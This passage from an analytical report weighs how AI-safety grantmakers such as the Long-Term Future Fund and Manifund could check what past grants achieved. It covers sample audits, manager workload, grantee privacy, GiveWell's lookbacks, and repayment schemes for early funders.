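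The best argument against more evaluations came from a reader of Sempere's private verdicts on the 2018 and 2019 grantees, who thought that few of them were surprising and that most people who followed the relevant forums could have guessed them. If grantmakers already know who did well, an evaluation won't improve their choices much. But donors outside the field can't make these guesses, and people easily feel unsurprised after seeing the answer. Grantmakers could test whether they already know the results by writing down their guesses before the evaluator starts.

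A sample therefore looks worth its cost, but a full count probably isn't. The extra $370,000 would mostly buy precision that donors don't need, and could instead fund eight or nine more grants. This conclusion assumes that the checks are quick and cheap. If each one took ten hours from an expert who charges $300 an hour, the sample would cost $240,000, and the fund would have much more reason to hesitate.

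### Managers with other jobs

The LTFF's managers didn't have time for even a cheap evaluation. They generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund alongside other jobs, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee. Meanwhile, the fund's workload grew from 211 applications and 34 grants in 2020 to 878 applications and 263 grants in the year to March 2023. Bergal wrote that the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

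If five managers each worked six hours a week, evaluating those 263 grants at five hours each would have taken all of their time for 44 weeks. Evaluating the sample of 80 would have taken 13 weeks, during which nobody would have answered new applicants. An outsider working full time could have evaluated the sample in ten weeks.

One commenter on Nicolae's post suggested spending 2% of the grant money on an outside evaluator. Another thought 2% to 8% was reasonable but doubted that funders would like it. In the LTFF's busiest year covered in this report, 2% would have been $182,000, more than four times the cost of the sample.

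Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't solve every problem, as the LTFF's disappointing commission suggests. Someone who understands alignment research well enough to judge it may be a friend or former colleague of the grantees, while someone with no connections may need the managers to explain why the work mattered. But an outsider can usually tell whether a project happened at all.

A former manager thought EA Funds should hire people with more time and less expertise. The manager had become skeptical of a system that moved money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision. The Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and planned to hire an associate, should find it easier to follow up on its grants than the LTFF did.

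### Protecting people whose projects failed

Sempere showed his verdicts on individual grantees to some of the LTFF's managers, and some found them at least somewhat useful. He chose not to publish them because he assumed most of the grantees had taken sensible risks in good faith, and a bad review might make them feel worse or lead others to treat them badly. His judgements were also fairly speculative, so publishing them might harm people he had misjudged.

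This is a good reason to withhold individuals' names but a weak one to withhold totals. Sempere published a table of results without most of the names. An evaluator could also ask each grantee for permission, and at least one 2019 grantee told Sempere he could publish their verdict.

Totals aren't perfectly anonymous either. CFAR's $150,000 grant was so much larger than the others that a reader can work out roughly where it belongs in Sempere's table. An evaluator could avoid this by publishing the number of grants in each category without the amounts, or by reporting the largest grants separately with the recipients' consent.

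Organizations have a weaker claim than individuals to protection from public evaluation. Donors don't need to read about a student who spent a summer trying research and found it didn't suit them, but a group that takes $100,000 to start a public programme can reasonably expect people to ask later whether it started one.

Some work has to stay private because publishing it would be dangerous or would spoil a negotiation. The managers can still count grants for such work in the totals, but donors have to trust the managers' judgment of it unless an outside evaluator agrees to see the work in confidence.

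### Results that take years and are hard to value

Other results are simply hard to find, as Sempere discovered. Emailing the grantees would solve much of this.

A harder problem is that grantmakers can leave before important results appear. During Bergal's three years at the LTFF, two of the existing managers left, and three others joined and left. An evaluation in 2026 of grants from 2021 would therefore provide little evidence about how a new team chooses grants.

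Donors could still use an evaluation to judge the people who chose those grants. Habryka is now involved in grantmaking at Lightcone Commons, and Hubinger chose grants for Manifund after working for the LTFF. If the fund linked each result to the manager who led the original evaluation of the grant, donors could track a manager's record from one fund to the next. But each manager would have few grants, and even with 40, the success rate would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points. Donors could therefore spot a very bad record but couldn't rank the good ones.

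Grantmakers also have no common unit for the value of alignment research. In the 2020 thread, a reader asked whether the LTFF's managers had at least forecast what each grant would achieve, and they had not. Habryka had tried forecasting in his work on LessWrong and said that a useful set of predictions took him at least five to ten hours to write. He expected five "relatively disagreeable people" to take a long time to agree on the wording. At $100 an hour, the forecasts would cost $500 to $1,000 per grant, at least as much as the later check.

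The reader answered that the managers didn't have to agree, since each could forecast whichever questions seemed sensible. Someone else suggested that managers forecast whether they would still be very excited about a grant in 12, 24 or 120 months, a question that takes almost no time to write. A third participant worried that managers would persuade themselves that their past decisions were good, and preferred predicting how an informed person outside the fund would later rate the grant out of ten. This participant planned to encourage the funds to try that approach.

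Such a rating measures opinion, but it can still reveal a mistake. Suppose a manager expects the outsider to give 30 of 50 grants at least seven out of ten, and only 15 score that high. The manager was too optimistic, or the two disagree about what good work looks like. Either would be useful to know before choosing the next 50 grants.

### What Giving What We Can looked at

The LTFF didn't need outcome data to win a recommendation from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity and advises them on where to give. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the organization named the LTFF one of its top-rated funds and promised it half the budget of a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. The other half went to a fund run by Longview.

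Its researchers spent an average of ten working days on each organization they assessed, including planning and correspondence. They found that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, and that it could use more money. They wanted it to record more of its reasoning and answer applicants sooner. None of their main published findings about the LTFF concerned what had become of past grantees. They had limited access to the information they needed, partly because the fund wasn't set up for this kind of evaluation.

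It was reasonable to spend ten days examining the LTFF's applicants and selection process, because a fund that attracts good applicants and chooses carefully will probably make better grants. But the researchers could have reached the same findings even if most of the grantees had stopped work soon afterward. They recommended the LTFF partly because they knew of no clearly better option for reducing catastrophic risks, and none of the competing funds had to show a success rate either.

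In 2026, both funds that Giving What We Can had recommended in this area announced that they were closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the organization approached eight possible replacements about an assessment, but only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready. The organization will wait until early 2027 for the rest. Until then, it is holding back at least part of the money donors have given since October.

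The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to take part in the 2027 assessment. This gives it a financial reason to keep good records, which the LTFF seems to have lacked. But the fund opened in August 2026, so its oldest grants will be only about half a year old. Giving What We Can will again have to judge mostly how the fund chooses grants, unless it returns a few years later to see what the grants achieved.

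### What GiveWell learned from checking

GiveWell's lookbacks show what outcome data can add. New Incentives pays small amounts of cash to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring children to be vaccinated. GiveWell's first grant to it was about twice as cost-effective as expected, because the programme reached about twice as many children as expected and enrolled each one at half the expected cost.

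A 2022 grant of about $65 million funded a chlorine dispenser programme run by the charity Evidence Action, which monitored how many households were using the dispensers to treat their water. A separate study in Kenya then found much lower rates of use than Evidence Action had, so GiveWell and Evidence Action commissioned independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi. The surveys found about a third as many people using the dispensers as GiveWell had estimated, and GiveWell decided not to renew the grant.

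GiveWell also struggled to work out what would have happened anyway. It spent $13 million on advice to Tanzania's government about treating childhood pneumonia. The share of health facilities that stocked the right antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government had already been working towards this. GiveWell found that the antibiotic's availability had grown faster than that of drugs the programme hadn't targeted. This is helpful evidence, though GiveWell is less confident in this lookback than in the others.

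Alignment funders can't copy most of these methods. A theory of how neural networks learn has no equivalent of a household survey, and $13 million is more than the LTFF gave out in its busiest year. But funders can learn from the chlorine grant, at little cost, that a grantee's own monitoring can be badly wrong without anyone acting in bad faith.

GiveWell's experience is also mildly reassuring for funders who fear that admitting failures will scare donors away. It has publicly discussed a $65 million grant that did much worse than planned, and it still expects to direct more money in 2026 than ever before. That doesn't show that donors reward honesty. Coefficient Giving greatly increased its support for GiveWell's recommendations that year because it expected future giving to grow. GiveWell could also report a success alongside the failure, while a small fund might have only failures to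 show in its first few years.

In 2021, after Sempere published his review, someone at EA Funds floated the idea of paying $2,000 for any evaluation that got more than 120 points from readers of the EA Forum, whatever it concluded. They admitted that people could game this. The larger weakness is that popular evaluations aren't necessarily careful. But $2,000 would pay for 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, perhaps enough for a brief search like Sempere's, and a fund could easily afford it.

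### Short reports with random audits

A commenter on Nicolae's post suggested a cheaper routine. The fund would automatically send each grantee a form listing what they had promised in their application and asking how much of it they had done. Someone would then check a random sample of the answers to give grantees a reason to be honest.

The audits would also let the fund correct the results. Suppose 200 grantees reply and 160 of them say they delivered what they promised. An auditor checks 40 of those claims and finds that ten, or a quarter, are wrong. If the same is true of the unchecked claims, about 120 of the 200 grantees delivered, so the fund should report a success rate of 60% rather than 80%. At five hours per audit and $100 an hour, the 40 audits would cost $20,000.

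People who don't reply are a bigger problem, because they may be the ones whose projects failed. The fund could require an answer before considering another application from the same person, though this wouldn't affect anyone who has left the field. The auditor could also spend some of the time looking for a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

The LTFF's progress reports already contained much of the material an evaluation would need, and in 2024 a manager offered to compare Nicolae's list of disappointing grants with those reports. A successor could start with a ten-minute form for grantees and would have its first results in a year.

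EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund, with breakdowns by cause area, grant size and "impact assessment", and explanations of representative grants. It wants people to judge the fund by these reports. Three months is too short to learn how a new organization turned out, so the reports will be most useful if each also revisits grants made a year or two earlier. Readers will also need to know who picks the representative grants and how.

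### Adding results to public records

Manifund is closer to having a usable public record, missing only the results of its grants. The record often includes the regrantor's reasons from the time, so an evaluator who collected the results could compare them with what the regrantor expected, without relying on anyone's memory.

Spending an hour looking into each of the 201 projects would cost about $20,000, or 0.4% of the money regranted. Even a column marking each project as "finished", "still going", "stopped" or "couldn't find out" would let donors calculate the rate of each outcome.

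For example, Gavin Leech gave $97,000 in August 2025 to a feature film about humanity gradually losing power to AI. He trusted the filmmakers partly because he could confirm that their methods were more than ten times cheaper than ordinary production. Checking whether they have finished the film should take minutes. Finding out whether it changed how anyone thinks about AI could take a much larger study, but a record of whether the film was finished would be useful even without one.

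Manifund's openness may lead regrantors to avoid projects whose failure would embarrass them. But regrantors already choose grants under their own names, and several have funded odd projects. For example, Leech and three others gave a total of $1,150 to a pilot experiment on needing less sleep.

### Paying back early funders

Some people would rather reward good early grants than write reports about them. One way is for more funders to offer repayment, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund already does for its speculation grantors. If a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave it $500,000, then $50,000 of the larger grant would go back to the small funder. The later grant would serve as the test, so nobody would have to do a separate evaluation.

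This scheme risks rewarding people for predicting what other funders will do. Suppose two people each start with $100,000 for early grants and can spend only what they get back. If one picks projects with a 90% chance of later funding and the other picks strange projects with a 10% chance, then after three rounds the first has about $73,000 left on average and the second has $100. The second person might have found the only project that larger funders would never have noticed, yet would still have lost nearly all their influence.

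The first person helps good projects start sooner, so the scheme works well for speeding up funding. But using it to measure good judgement has the same flaw as valuing Timaeus by the money it later raised.

Flat repayment also pays too little for a huge success. If someone makes 20 grants of $50,000 and one project becomes very important, they get back only $50,000 of their $1 million. Manifund wants to solve this with an impact market, in which early donors own a share of the credit for a project and can sell it later. If a buyer paid 30 times the original grant for the successful one, the donor would have $1.5 million to spend on new projects. Manifund imagines that its regrantors might have sold their share of Timaeus when it merged into Resolution and reinvested the money.

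The buyer's $1.5 million would pay for work that had already happened, so it would do good only if the seller, or others hoping for the same reward, then made better early grants than the buyer could. That is possible, but the buyer would have to choose carefully, because early donors will learn to look for fashionable groups if the market overpays for them.

One participant in the discussion of Manifund's post on the timing of donations wanted to go further and repay any donor who had backed an excellent project, even if they hadn't joined a particular round or system. To do this, someone would first have to work out which projects had been excellent.
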